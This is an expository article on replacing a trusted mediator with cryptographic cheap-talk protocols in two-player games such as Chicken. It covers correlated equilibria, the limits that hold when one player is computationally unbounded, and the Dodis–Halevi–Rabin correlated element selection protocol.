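# Replacing a trusted mediator by a protocol when one player is computationally unbounded

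## The mediator, the two players and the tools of a protocol

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted third party who helps players coordinate. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everybody knows and privately tells each player which action to take. The players are free to ignore this advice, but for a suitable distribution, following it is each player's best choice, and they can earn more than they would without the mediator. Robert Aumann described such arrangements in 1974. Since 2000, cryptographers have known how two players can replace the mediator by exchanging encrypted messages before the game, so that each ends up with the advice the mediator would have given. This works only if neither player has the computing power to break the encryption. If one of them does, the players keep only part of what the mediator offered. How much they keep depends on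 the payoffs they aim at, the protocol, and which player takes which role in it.

### Chicken, with and without a mediator

The usual example is the game of Chicken. Two players choose at the same moment between chickening out (C) and daring (D). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| D | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of independent strategies such that neither player gains by changing his own. Chicken has three. Two are (D,C), where the row player dares and the payoffs are 5 and 1, and (C,D), where the payoffs are 1 and 5. In the third, each player tosses a fair coin between C and D. When the other player does this, C earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average and D earns (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so neither player gains by switching, but both dare a quarter of the time. Both would do better at (C,C) than with the coin tosses, but (C,C)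 is not an equilibrium because either player can raise his payoff from 4 to 5 by daring.

Suppose both players see a public coin toss. They play (D,C) on heads and (C,D) on tails, so each expects 3. This agreement is self-enforcing because (D,C) and (C,D) are both Nash equilibria, and it needs no secrecy. Payoffs that a public lottery over Nash equilibria can give are called convex-hull payoffs. If both players must get the same payoff, the most each can get this way is 3.

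Dodis, Halevi and Rabin show in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* that a mediator can do better. The mediator draws (C,C), (C,D) or (D,C) with probability 1/3 each and tells each player only his own move. Each player's average payoff is (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3. The row player gains nothing by disobeying. If he hears D, he knows that the column player has heard C, because (D,D) is never drawn, so obeying earns him 5 and disobeying 4. If he hears C, the column player is equally likely to have heard C or D, so obeying earns him (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, and playing D earns the same, (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. The same holds for the column player.

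Let p be the probability of (C,C). A row player who hears C stays with C only if (C,D) is at least as likely as (C,C), and the column player likewise needs (D,C) to be at least as likely as (C,C), so p cannot exceed 1/3. The two payoffs add up to 8 in (C,C), to 6 in the cells where one player dares, and to 0 in (D,D), so their expected sum is at most 6 + 2p, or 20/3. No mediator can therefore give both players more than 10/3, and giving both exactly 10/3 requires p = 1/3, which leaves a player who hears C indifferent between C and D. A mediator can also leave both players worse off than the coin-tossing equilibrium does. Dodis and Rabin point out in *Cryptography and Game Theory* that drawing (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D) with probability 1/3 each is also self-enforcing but gives each player only 2.

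The general definition puts the obedience check into one line. A distribution p over action pairs is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action a that the first player may hear and every action a′ that he might play instead,

Σ_b p(a, b) · u₁(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(a, b) · u₁(a′, b),

where b runs over the second player's actions and u₁ is the first player's payoff, and if the matching inequality holds for the second player. Dividing both sides by the probability of hearing a turns them into the conditional averages computed above. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, define a Nash equilibrium as the special case in which p is a product, so that one player's action carries no information about the other's. The concept also has a justification that involves no mediator. According to Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian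 Rationality*, players who share a common prior, and whose rationality is common knowledge, necessarily end in a correlated equilibrium.

### What a protocol has to copy

Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, divide the mediator's work into sampling the action pair and privately telling each player their own action. A trusted outsider can easily do either task, but two players without a mediator must do both at once.

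The draw must come from the right distribution even if one player tries to bias it, since a row player who controlled it would pick (D,C) every time. Privacy is harder to achieve, and Chicken shows how much a leak can harm a player. Suppose that the row player secretly learns the column player's recommendation. He changes his behaviour only when both have heard C. He now dares and gets 5 instead of 4, while the column player falls from 4 to 1. This case has probability 1/3, so the row player's average rises from 10/3 to 11/3 and the column player's drops from 10/3 to 7/3, below the 3 that a public coin would have given him.

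A mediator also tells each player his action, whereas in a protocol one player usually learns his action first and can then stop sending messages. Hubáček and colleagues treat this as one of the main differences between a mediator and a protocol. In Chicken, a player who learns that his action is C expects only 2.5 from continuing, and he may prefer what happens after a breakdown. Cryptography alone does not remove this problem. For two bounded players, one of whom may cheat, the general results that Dodis and Rabin list guarantee correct and private outputs, but not that both players receive them. The strategies must therefore specify what a player does if the other stops.

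For that reason, the analysis treats the talk and the game as one extended game. The players exchange messages for as long as the protocol prescribes, then choose their actions simultaneously. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and the payoffs depend only on the final actions. Neither player can refuse to play, so a complete strategy must specify which action he takes if the conversation goes wrong. Dodis and colleagues observe that talking cannot get the players more than a mediator could, because any payoffs they reach in a Nash equilibrium of the extended game also come from some correlated equilibrium of the game itself.

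### Bounded and unbounded players

Before the talk starts, the players fix a security parameter k, which sets the length of the keys. Chicken does not change with k. A bounded player can use only probabilistic polynomial-time strategies, meaning that he may toss coins but must keep his number of steps below some fixed power of k. An unbounded player has no such limit, so he can try every key.

A bounded player may still break a code by luck. A random guess at a 5-bit key is right with probability 1/32, so the most we can require is that his chance of success shrinks fast as the key grows. The standard requirement is that this chance be a negligible function of the key length k. A function δ is negligible if, for every constant c, δ(k) is smaller than 1/kᶜ for all sufficiently large k. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, but 1/k¹⁰ is not.

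A small game in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) shows how much the difference between the two kinds of player matters. It uses a one-way permutation f, which reshuffles the strings of n bits in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but cryptographers have candidates that have resisted attack. The first player chooses a string x and sends f(x). The second player answers with a string z. He gets 1 if z = x and −1 if not, and the first player gets the opposite.

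An unbounded second player can compute f on each of the 2ⁿ strings until the output matches the string he received, so he always answers correctly. He wins in every Nash equilibrium of the game. When x is random, a bounded second player succeeds with only negligible probability ε, whatever method he uses, so his expected payoff is −1 + 2ε and he might as well guess at random. (The paper calls this expected payoff negligible, but strictly, only its excess over −1 is negligible.) The rules and messages are the same in both cases, so the difference between a payoff of almost −1 and a payoff of 1 is due only to the second player's computing power.

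### The tools and the two kinds of guarantee

A protocol that replaces the mediator must hide some information, such as which action pair was selected, and fix other information so that nobody can change the pair afterwards.

A protocol can hide information with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt efficiently. In the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol, one player encrypts the list of action pairs under his own key and sends it to the other. The encryption must also be committing, meaning that each ciphertext has only one possible decryption. Otherwise, the player who encrypted the list could later choose which decryption to reveal.

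In a commitment, the sender fixes a value and reveals it later, as if it were in a sealed envelope. The hiding property keeps the value secret from the receiver until then, and the binding property stops the sender from changing it. In oblivious transfer, the sender holds several items and the receiver learns only the one he chooses, without the sender finding out which it was. Two bounded players can use oblivious transfer to build a secure protocol for any joint computation, including the mediator's draw.

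A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true, for instance "this encrypted list is a reshuffling of the agreed one", without revealing anything else. Soundness, the property that the verifier will not accept a false statement, holds against every prover in a zero-knowledge proof, but only against computationally bounded provers in a zero-knowledge argument.

Each tool therefore protects each side from the other, but not equally well. Protection is statistical if it holds, up to a negligible error, against an opponent of any power, and computational if it holds only against bounded opponents. Formally, both definitions depend on whether a test can tell what happens in the protocol from what ought to happen. They differ only in the tests considered, which are all tests for statistical protection and polynomial-time tests for computational protection. In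 their usual designs, the tools divide as follows.

| Tool | Statistical protection | Computational protection |
|---|---|---|
| Committing public-key encryption | Receiver: the encrypting player cannot open a ciphertext in two ways | Encrypting player: the receiver cannot read the ciphertext |
| Statistically binding commitment | Receiver: the sender cannot change the value | Sender: the receiver cannot read the value early |
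| Statistically hiding commitment | Sender: the receiver cannot read the value early | Receiver: the sender cannot change the value |
| Oblivious transfer, first type | Receiver: the sender does not learn the choice | Sender: the receiver does not learn the other items |
| Oblivious transfer, second type | Sender: the receiver does not learn the other items | Receiver: the sender does not learn the choice |
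| Zero-knowledge proof | Verifier: no false statement passes | Prover: the verifier learns nothing more |
| Zero-knowledge argument | Prover: the verifier learns nothing more | Verifier: no false statement passes |

An unbounded receiver can break the encryption with the public key. He encrypts every possible message with every possible string of random bits until one result matches the ciphertext. Because the encryption is committing, the message that gives the match must be the one that was encrypted.

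Commitment has two rows because no single scheme gives statistical protection to both sides. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Equilibria* that no scheme is both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Allowing a small error does not help, as the following argument shows.

Suppose a commitment to a single bit hides it statistically with error ε, so the messages the receiver sees have almost the same distribution whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the sender commits honestly to 0, then except with probability at most ε, some string of random bits would have led an honest sender with bit 1 to send exactly the same messages. A bounded sender cannot find that string, but an unbounded one can find it by exhaustive search and open the commitment as 1, and the receiver will accept. This succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, so better hiding makes binding weaker against an unbounded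 sender. Conversely, if the messages nearly always fit only one value, an unbounded receiver can learn the bit by trying all possible openings.

So a designer has to choose which player to protect absolutely. The same assumption is enough for either choice. Gradwohl and colleagues recall that any one-way permutation yields both a perfectly binding commitment and a perfectly hiding one, though the binding one takes a single message and the hiding one takes n − 1 in the construction they cite. Protocols with physical objects can avoid the choice because a paper envelope hides and binds at once.

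Oblivious transfer has the same conflict. If the players could protect both sides statistically by exchanging messages alone, they could build a commitment that hides and binds statistically, and no such commitment exists. For zero-knowledge proofs, the known protection depends on what a protocol asks its players to prove. The known proofs for arbitrary statements that a short certificate can confirm rely on computational assumptions to protect the prover, and most theorists doubt that this can be avoided. Some particular statements, such as that two networks are the same up to a renaming of their points, have proofs that protect both sides statistically.

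### Two notions of equilibrium

Dodis and colleagues judge their protocol by a version of Nash equilibrium for bounded players. A pair of polynomial-time strategies (s₁, s₂) in the extended game is a computational Nash equilibrium if for every polynomial-time alternatives s₁′ and s₂′ there is a negligible function μ such that

u₁(s₁′, s₂) ≤ u₁(s₁, s₂) + μ(k) and u₂(s₁, s₂′) ≤ u₂(s₁, s₂) + μ(k).

The slack μ(k) allows for lucky guesses, on the assumption that nobody abandons a strategy for so little.

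Psomas and colleagues object to that assumption with an example in which one player commits to a string and the other has to guess it. Even a bounded player always does slightly better by attacking the commitment than by guessing blindly, and a slight advantage is worth a great deal if the prize is large enough. The objection is sound where prizes grow with the security parameter. It matters little in Chicken, where all payoffs lie between 0 and 5, so an attack that succeeds with negligible probability adds at most five times that probability to the attacker's expected payoff. The restriction to polynomial-time alternatives is the more serious difficulty, because it leaves out everything that only an unbounded player could do.

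The remedy is to restrict the two players' strategies differently. Gradwohl and colleagues define a constrained game, in which each player has his own set of permitted strategies, and the two sets may differ. Here the unbounded player may use any strategy, and the bounded player only polynomial-time ones. We call a pair of strategies a one-sided equilibrium if neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another strategy he is permitted to use. When the protocol prescribes polynomial-time strategies to both players, every one-sided equilibrium is also a computational Nash equilibrium. The converse is false, because an unbounded player who can read his opponent's recommendation in Chicken gains 1/3, and longer keys do not reduce this gain.

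Whether a pair of strategies is a one-sided equilibrium can depend on which player is unbounded. In the one-way permutation game, suppose the first player chooses x at random and the second guesses at random. These strategies form a computational Nash equilibrium. They are not a one-sided equilibrium if the second player is unbounded, because he can invert f and win. If the first player is unbounded instead, they are a one-sided equilibrium, because every choice of x does equally well against a random guess and the bounded second player still cannot invert f.

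## Sorting the target payoff by what it demands of a protocol

Before choosing a protocol, the players should work out how much cryptography their target payoff needs. Hubáček and colleagues sort the payoff pairs of correlated equilibria into three classes, which they call trivial, Minicrypt and Cryptomania. The trivial class contains the Nash payoffs, which players can reach without talking because each can randomise alone. The Minicrypt class contains the other payoffs in the convex hull of the Nash payoffs, and to reach one the players need a lottery whose result both of them see. The Cryptomania class contains all remaining correlated equilibrium payoffs, which require advice that is both correlated and private. The last two names come from Russell Impagliazzo's hypothetical worlds. Minicrypt has one-way functions but no public-key encryption, and Cryptomania has both.

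### Where the payoffs of Chicken fall

The convex-hull payoffs of Chicken fill the triangle whose corners are the Nash payoffs (5,1), (1,5) and (2.5,2.5). A pair (u₁,u₂) lies in this triangle if it passes three tests:

u₁ + u₂ ≤ 6, 3u₁ + 5u₂ ≥ 20, 5u₁ + 3u₂ ≥ 20.

The payoff (3,3) passes all three tests. The mediator's (10/3,10/3) fails the first, since its sum is 20/3. The payoff (2,2), which a mediator can also achieve, fails the other two. The correlated equilibrium payoffs fill a quadrilateral with corners (5,1), (10/3,10/3), (1,5) and (2,2). Private advice is worthwhile only for payoffs in the thin triangle of this region above the line u₁ + u₂ = 6.

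It matters that the players classify the payoff rather than the distribution behind it. A mediator could also produce (3,3) by drawing (C,C) with probability 1/4, (C,D) and (D,C) with probability 1/3 each, and (D,D) with probability 1/12. This correlated equilibrium lies outside the convex hull, and copying it would take private advice, but a public coin gives the same payoff. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (Wang, Rane and Ishwar, 2013) gives an extreme case. If all payoffs in a game are equal, every distribution is a correlated equilibrium, so one player can draw both actions and tell the other his. The player who draws learns the other's action, but this harms nobody.

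### The limit for two unbounded players

Suppose both players are unbounded and exchange plain messages. Their private coin tosses, r₁ and r₂, start out independent. Each message from the first player depends only on r₁ and the earlier messages, so it narrows down r₁ and reveals nothing new about r₂. The second player's messages likewise narrow down only r₂. The pairs (r₁, r₂) that fit the full transcript therefore consist of every r₁ from one set combined with every r₂ from another, so the coins are still independent given the transcript. The final actions are also independent given the transcript, because each player computes his own from his coins and the transcript.

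If one player has a better reply to the other's remaining randomness after some transcript, an unbounded player can find it by listing all the coin tosses that fit the transcript. In an equilibrium, this can happen only after transcripts of probability zero, so every other transcript ends in a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The expected payoff is an average over transcripts, so it lies in the convex hull of the Nash equilibrium payoffs. This holds even if the messages are encrypted, because the proof covers every possible conversation.

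The equilibrium notions used here allow a small gain from deviating, so it is worth checking that the limit is not fragile. In Chicken, let x and y be the probabilities with which the row and column players dare after a given transcript, and let R be the total that the two could gain by switching to their best replies. The payoffs then add up to 6 + E, where E = 2(1 − x − y − 2xy). E is never more than 2R:

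- If x and y are both at most 1/2, then 2R − E = 2 − 4x − 4y + 12xy. This expression is smallest at a corner of the permitted square, where it is 0.
- If x ≤ 1/2 ≤ y, then 2R − E = 4x(3y − 1), which is not negative. The opposite case is symmetric.
- If both are at least 1/2, E is negative.

Averaging over transcripts gives the same inequality for the whole protocol. For (10/3,10/3), E is 2/3, so the gains available to two unbounded players add up to at least 1/3, however long the keys are. A row player who secretly reads his opponent's recommendation gains 1/3 by himself, so the column player need not be able to gain anything. A protocol may therefore still work with one unbounded player, provided that the whole gain is available only to the bounded player, who would have to break a code to get it.

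Wang and colleagues prove a matching result about distributions, in which the opponent may do anything, not only what benefits him. Two cells of the payoff table are linked if both have positive probability and they share a row or a column. Players who send their messages simultaneously can sample the distribution securely exactly when the two players' actions are independent within each connected block of cells. They can therefore sample a coin toss between (C,D) and (D,C) securely, since each cell is its own block. The mediator's distribution in Chicken doesn't meet the condition, because its three cells form a single block in which a D for one player rules out a D for the other.

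### What the limit assumes about timing

Under the limit, unbounded players get at most the convex hull. Whether they get all of it depends on the order in which they speak. The classic analysis, Aumann and Hart's *Long Cheap Talk* (2003), characterises the equilibrium payoffs of two-person games in which one side is better informed and the players may talk at length before acting. Wang and colleagues specialise the result to games without private information, such as Chicken, and find that the players can reach every convex-hull payoff if both send their messages simultaneously in each round.

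A public lottery is easy if the players send messages simultaneously. Each player sends a random bit, and they play (D,C) if the bits are equal and (C,D) if not. Neither can bias the result as long as the other's bit is random, and if one player doesn't send a valid bit, the other uses his own bit as the lottery result. If the players send their bits in turn, the second sees the first bit and chooses his own to get the outcome he prefers.

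Game theorists call turn-taking "polite talk", which *Cheap-Talk with Random Stopping* defines as the variant in which only one player sends a message in each period. According to Wang and colleagues, unbounded players who talk politely can reach only the biconvex span of the Nash payoffs, which is a subset of the hull. In Chicken we can work out this subset by hand. When a player speaks, his own expected payoff must be the same after every message he is willing to send, since otherwise he would always send the best one. Each message therefore changes only the listener's expected payoff. Because the speaker's expected payoff is fixed and the listener's stays the same on average, the product of the two also stays the same on average throughout the talk.

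A fair lottery between (5,1) and (1,5) breaks this rule. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 before the lottery and 5 after it, whichever outcome is drawn. Every other lottery over the three Nash payoffs also breaks it, because whatever raises one player's payoff lowers the other's, which lowers the average product. So in Chicken, two unbounded players who speak in turn reach only the three Nash payoffs. In some other games, polite talk reaches more payoffs, but Wang and colleagues note that Nash payoffs dominate all the added ones.

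| Payoff | Example in Chicken | Two bounded players, speaking in turn | Two unbounded players, speaking at once | Two unbounded players, speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5,1) | No talk needed | Reachable | Reachable |
| Convex-hull, not Nash | (3,3) | One-way functions suffice | Reachable | Not reachable in Chicken |
| Outside the hull | (10/3,10/3) | Oblivious transfer suffices | Not reachable | Not reachable |

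Messages over a network normally arrive one after another, so anyone relying on the fourth column has to explain what makes them simultaneous.

### A shared lottery needs one-way functions

Bounded players can imitate simultaneity with a commitment. One player commits to a bit, the other announces his, and the first opens the commitment. Gradwohl and colleagues built on one-way functions a protocol that reaches every convex-hull payoff. Hubáček and colleagues show that, for at least some games, the players cannot manage with less. Their example is a harsher relative of Chicken:

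| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| D | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

Tossing a coin between (D,C) and (C,D) gives each player 2 on average. If a protocol reaches (2,2) in a computational Nash equilibrium, it must end in these two cells, each half the time, because only their payoffs add up to 4.

The players can turn this protocol into a coin flip by holding the conversation without playing the game. The row player calls heads if he would have dared, and tails otherwise. The column player calls heads if he would have played C, and tails if he would have dared. Honest players always agree, and each result has probability 1/2.

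The row player has no efficient way to make the column player call heads with probability p noticeably above 1/2. If he had one, he could use it before the real game and then dare. The column player would play C with probability p, so the row player would earn 4p, which is more than 2, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. By the same argument, the column player cannot efficiently push the coin towards tails. Cryptographers call such a protocol a weak coin flip, because it only prevents each player from biasing the coin in his own favour and he may still bias it against himself. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that even a weak coin flip implies the existence of one-way functions.

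The theorem concerns one payoff in one game. It shows that a general method for convex-hull payoffs needs one-way functions, but leaves open whether each such payoff needs them.

### The best fair payoff in Chicken needs oblivious transfer

For payoffs outside the hull, Hubáček and colleagues use a version of Chicken with larger numbers:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 15, 15 | 6, 21 |
| D | 21, 6 | 0, 0 |

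They show that any computational Nash equilibrium with payoffs (14,14) gives the players oblivious transfer. They first determine which actions the players must take, then show that the conversation leaks nothing, and then build the transfer. This summary leaves out negligible errors.

The same argument that fixed the mediator's distribution for (10/3,10/3) determines the actions here. A player told to play C who dares instead gains 6 if the other plays C and loses 6 if the other dares, so the probability β of (C,C) again cannot exceed 1/3. The payoffs sum to 30 in (C,C) and to 27 when only one player dares, so their expected sum is at most 27 + 3β, which reaches 28 only if β = 1/3. The protocol therefore has to draw (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) with equal probability, as the mediator does.

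The messages could still reveal more than a mediator would. If the row player heard C, his view, meaning his coins and all the messages he has seen, should look the same whether the column player heard C or D. Suppose an efficient test can tell the difference. It outputs "the other heard C" with probability q₁ when the column player heard C and with probability q₀ when the column player heard D, so its advantage is δ = q₁ − q₀. The row player dares whenever the test gives that output. If the column player heard C, daring earns 21 instead of 15, so the row player gains 6 with probability q₁. If the column player heard D, daring earns 0 instead of 6, so the row player loses 6 with probability q₀. Adding the two cases gives 6q₁ − 6q₀ = 6δ.

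Hubáček and colleagues state the gain in this form, which omits the 1/3 probability of each case. Over the whole game, the player gains 2δ. The proof still holds because if δ were not negligible, 2δ would not be either, and the strategies would not be a computational Nash equilibrium. The conversation therefore hides the other player's recommendation from every efficient test.

The remaining step is to build oblivious transfer from private draws from three cells. In the target version, due to Michael Rabin, the sender gets a random bit, and the receiver learns it with probability 1/2 and otherwise learns nothing. The sender cannot tell which happened. Players who follow the instructions can do this simply by running the protocol twice. The row player, who acts as the sender, then says whether he heard C once and D once. If not, they start again. If so, his secret bit is the position of the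 D. The column player must have heard C in the run where the row player heard D, and heard C or D with equal chance in the other run. If he heard D in one run, he knows that the row player heard C there, and so learns the bit. If he heard C both times, he knows nothing about it. A pair of runs is usable with probability 4/9, so the players need 4.5 runs on average.

Oblivious transfer against players who follow the instructions is enough to build secure two-party computation even against players who do not.

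All of this also applies to the payoff (10/3,10/3) in the Chicken game with payoffs 4, 1, 5 and 0. Compared with yielding, daring gains 1 if the other player yields and loses 1 if the other player dares, so a test with advantage δ raises the expected payoff by δ/3.

Conversely, Dodis and colleagues proved that secure two-party protocols, which oblivious transfer provides, suffice to achieve the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium, although the threats that deter players from deviating may not be credible. Amparo Urbano and Jose Vila made a similar claim in *Computational Complexity and Communication* (*Econometrica*, 2002). According to Hubáček and colleagues, Teague's 2008 comment in the same journal, *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games*, showed that Urbano and Vila's approach is flawed, so their construction is not a sound basis for further work.

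### Does every payoff outside the hull need it?

Hubáček and colleagues conjecture that any protocol that reaches a payoff outside the convex hull would yield oblivious transfer. As evidence, they prove this for perfect implementations, which reveal to each player only his own recommendation.

The players can use the recommendations as a noisy channel. They collect many draws and keep only those in which each of them was recommended one of two chosen actions. The first player then deletes some draws so that his two actions are equally frequent. To send a bit, he announces the position of a draw in which he was recommended the action that stands for that bit. The second player reads his own recommendation in that draw as a bit. With the mediator's distribution in Chicken, when the first player is told D, the second is always told C, and when the first is told C, the second is told C or D with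 equal chance. One of the two bits therefore always arrives correctly, and the other is flipped half the time. Claude Crépeau, Kirill Morozov and Stefan Wolf had shown in 2004 that two players can build oblivious transfer from any nontrivial noisy channel, with security that does not depend on computational assumptions.

The line is trivial for every pair of recommendations to the first player only if any two recommendations lead to either identical or completely disjoint expectations about the second player. The distribution then splits into blocks, and the players' actions are independent within each block. The obedience conditions make every block a Nash equilibrium, so the whole distribution lies in the convex hull of the Nash equilibria. Therefore, if a distribution lies outside the hull, some pair of recommendations gives a nontrivial line.

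A real protocol also leaves a transcript, which may contain hints about the players' advice. At (10/3,10/3) a player who hears C is indifferent, so he could profit from even the slightest hint about the other's advice, and the equilibrium therefore rules out hints. Less ambitious payoffs don't rule out every hint. Suppose the players in Chicken aim at (3.1,3.1) by drawing (C,C) with probability 0.1 and the other two cells with probability 0.45 each. For a player who hears C, the probability that the other also heard C is then 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. He would gain by daring only if a hint raised this probability above 1/2, so an equilibrium can allow weaker hints. Nobody has shown that the players can still extract oblivious transfer from a conversation that contains such hints. The inequality for unbounded players does show that the conversation must hide something, since E is 0.2 here and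 the possible gains add up to at least 0.1.

The conjecture still seems to be open. Hubáček and Yeo (2026) cite the 2013 result only for "interesting classes of correlated equilibria" and look for a way around private advice. In their scheme, both players deposit money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which draws an action pair and publishes it. The deposits make it worthwhile to follow public advice, but the final payoffs depend on more than the actions, so this is no longer cheap talk in the sense used here. A related result suggests that private delivery is hard to achieve in other settings too. Azar, in a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studies a sender who has promised to inform a receiver according to a fixed random rule. Letting the receiver check that the sender applied the rule, without the sender learning which signal came out, requires the full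 power of secure two-party computation.

While the conjecture remains open, anyone choosing a protocol has reason to plan for oblivious transfer whenever the target payoff lies outside the hull, because the only known general construction needs it.

### Payoffs that depend on players not reading their own advice

Computational limits can also help the players who have them. In *Cryptographically Blinded Games* (2014), Hubáček and Park encrypt the actions so that a player can follow his recommendation without knowing what it is. They target the coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than correlated equilibrium because each player decides whether to follow his recommendation before hearing it. A player who declines never hears it and must act independently.

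In rock-paper-scissors with a bonus for ties, for example, a win pays 1, a loss −1, and a tie pays both players 1/2. A mediator draws one of the three moves at random and recommends it to both. Following the recommendation blindly pays 1/2. A player who declines faces an opponent whose move is random, so he earns (1/2 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/6, and both players therefore prefer to follow. This is not a correlated equilibrium, however, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the other will play rock, and he can win 1 with paper. Together, the obedience conditions imply that ties occur at most a third of the time in any correlated equilibrium, so if both players earn the same, they earn at most 1/6. Blinding gives each player 1/2, three times as much, without a binding contract.

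Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide in Chicken because each player has only two actions. A plan to dare regardless of the advice differs from obedience only when the advice is C, so it raises the player's expected payoff under exactly the same condition as disobeying after hearing C.

Hubáček and Park prove that for every computational coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game, the extended game has a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs. The extended game still uses a mediator, but everyone can verify its actions, and its output does not influence the players' choices. A version without computational assumptions requires at least four players and private channels between them.

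With two players and ordinary public-key encryption, one unbounded player can break the arrangement without looking at his opponent's ciphertext. In the rock-paper-scissors game, he decrypts his own recommendation, plays the move that beats it, and earns 1 every time, while his opponent's payoff drops from 1/2 to −1.

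## The Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol step by step

The known general construction for payoffs outside the convex hull relies on a theorem by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin. Suppose two bounded players can compute functions jointly and securely, so that each learns only his own output. Then for every correlated equilibrium of a game, the game preceded by cheap talk has a computational Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs. The theorem holds for any secure protocol. The Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol is a fast one for distributions that can be written as a short list of action pairs, such as the mediator's distribution in Chicken.

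### Why the players follow a protocol

Each player's strategy is to run the protocol for the mediator's draw and then play the action he receives. If the other player stops sending messages or fails a check, he switches to minimax punishment, which holds the other to the lowest payoff that an opponent can force on him. For the row player this minimax level is

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂).

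In Chicken, if the column player dares with probability y, the row player earns 4 − 3y from C and 5 − 5y from D. The larger of these payoffs is smallest at y = 1, where C earns 1 and D earns 0. The column player therefore punishes by daring, which holds the row player to the minimax payoff of 1. A Nash equilibrium allows such threats even if carrying them out would hurt the punisher, so it does not guarantee that they are credible.

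The threat deters a player only if obeying gives him at least as high a payoff as being punished. Suppose the row player hears a. Because the recommendations come from a correlated equilibrium, a is a best reply to the conditional distribution of the column player's action given a. A best reply to any distribution earns at least the minimax level v₁, which is the row player's best-reply payoff against the distribution that is worst for him. Obeying any recommendation therefore gives him an expected payoff of at least v₁. In Chicken, his expected payoff is 5 after hearing D and 2.5 after hearing C, while a punished player gets at most 1.

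The bound must hold for each recommendation separately, because a player who learns his action early can stop whenever he dislikes it. In an earlier draft, Dodis and colleagues compare only the average payoff with the minimax level, which doesn't rule out stopping early. The version they published at Crypto 2000 uses the stronger bound.

The rest of the proof compares the protocol with a slightly weakened mediator, who tells the row player his action first and lets him halt the procedure before the column player hears anything. Under the standard definition of security, a polynomial-time row player can bring about with this mediator anything he can bring about in the protocol, up to differences that no efficient test detects. The test may use the row player's final action and the column player's output, which is either an action or "abort".

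The payoff provides such a test. Suppose cheating in the protocol for Chicken earned the row player δ more than he could get with the weakened mediator. Payoffs lie between 0 and 5, so a test that accepts with probability equal to one fifth of his payoff would distinguish the two situations with advantage δ/5. Therefore δ must be negligible. With the weakened mediator, halting earns the row player at most v₁, and every recommendation is worth at least that much, so he gains nothing by halting. If he never halts, he faces an ordinary mediator, whom he cannot profitably disobey. The same argument applies to the column player.

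The threat of punishment therefore also deters players from stopping early. But the proof covers only polynomial-time cheating, so it gives no guarantee against an unbounded player.

Psomas and colleagues have since turned this kind of argument into a general theorem. If a game with idealised, unbreakable cryptography has an equilibrium, replacing the cryptography with a computationally secure protocol gives what they call a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. A player may then have deviations with higher payoffs, but only if no efficient test can distinguish those payoffs from the payoffs of obeying.

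### Drawing from a list when both players follow the rules

The fast protocol performs correlated element selection. Two players, the Preparer and the Chooser, know a list of pairs (a₁,b₁), …, (aₙ,bₙ). They want to pick a pair at random so that the Preparer learns only its first entry and the Chooser learns only its second. For the mediator's distribution in Chicken, the list is (C,C), (C,D), (D,C).

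The protocol's main tool is an encryption scheme whose ciphertexts can be re-randomised. Anyone with the public key can turn a ciphertext into a fresh random encryption of the same message without learning the message. They can also blind the ciphertext, which means combining the hidden message with a factor of their choice.

Dodis and colleagues begin with a protocol called CES-1 for "honest but curious" players, who follow every instruction but try to learn what they can from the messages they see.

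1. The Preparer shuffles the list, encrypts both entries of each pair under his own key and sends the n pairs of ciphertexts (cᵢ, dᵢ). If he left the list in its known order, the Chooser would know which pair he was picking, and with it the Preparer's action.
2. The Chooser picks a position ℓ at random. He re-randomises c_ℓ into a ciphertext e, blinds d_ℓ with a random factor β into a ciphertext f, and sends both. If he sent back c_ℓ unchanged, the Preparer would recognise it and know the whole pair. If he left out β, the Preparer would read the Chooser's action as he decrypted f.
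3. The Preparer decrypts e, which gives him his action. He also decrypts f, which gives him a random-looking value, and sends this value to the Chooser.
4. The Chooser removes β and has his action.

Neither player controls the draw, because the Preparer does not know which position the Chooser will pick and the Chooser does not know what each position contains.

Either player can cheat in CES-1. In Chicken, the Preparer could encrypt three copies of (D,C), so that he always dares while the Chooser yields. He could also return a false value in step 3. The Chooser could ignore the list, encrypt C himself with the public key and send that as e. The Preparer would then receive C as his recommendation every time, and the Chooser could dare and collect 5. The Chooser could also blind c_ℓ in place of d_ℓ, so that the Preparer unknowingly decrypts his own recommendation for the Chooser.

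### What changes when players may cheat

CES-2 is the protocol for players who may cheat. Because the Preparer generates the key, the Chooser must first check that it is sound. The encryption must be committing, so that the Preparer cannot open the Chooser's action in two ways. Re-randomising must also leave no trace of the original ciphertext, or the Preparer could work out which position the Chooser had picked. The Chooser need not check that the encryption is secret, because it hides the contents only from him, and a weak key would harm only the Preparer. The same key can be used for many runs.

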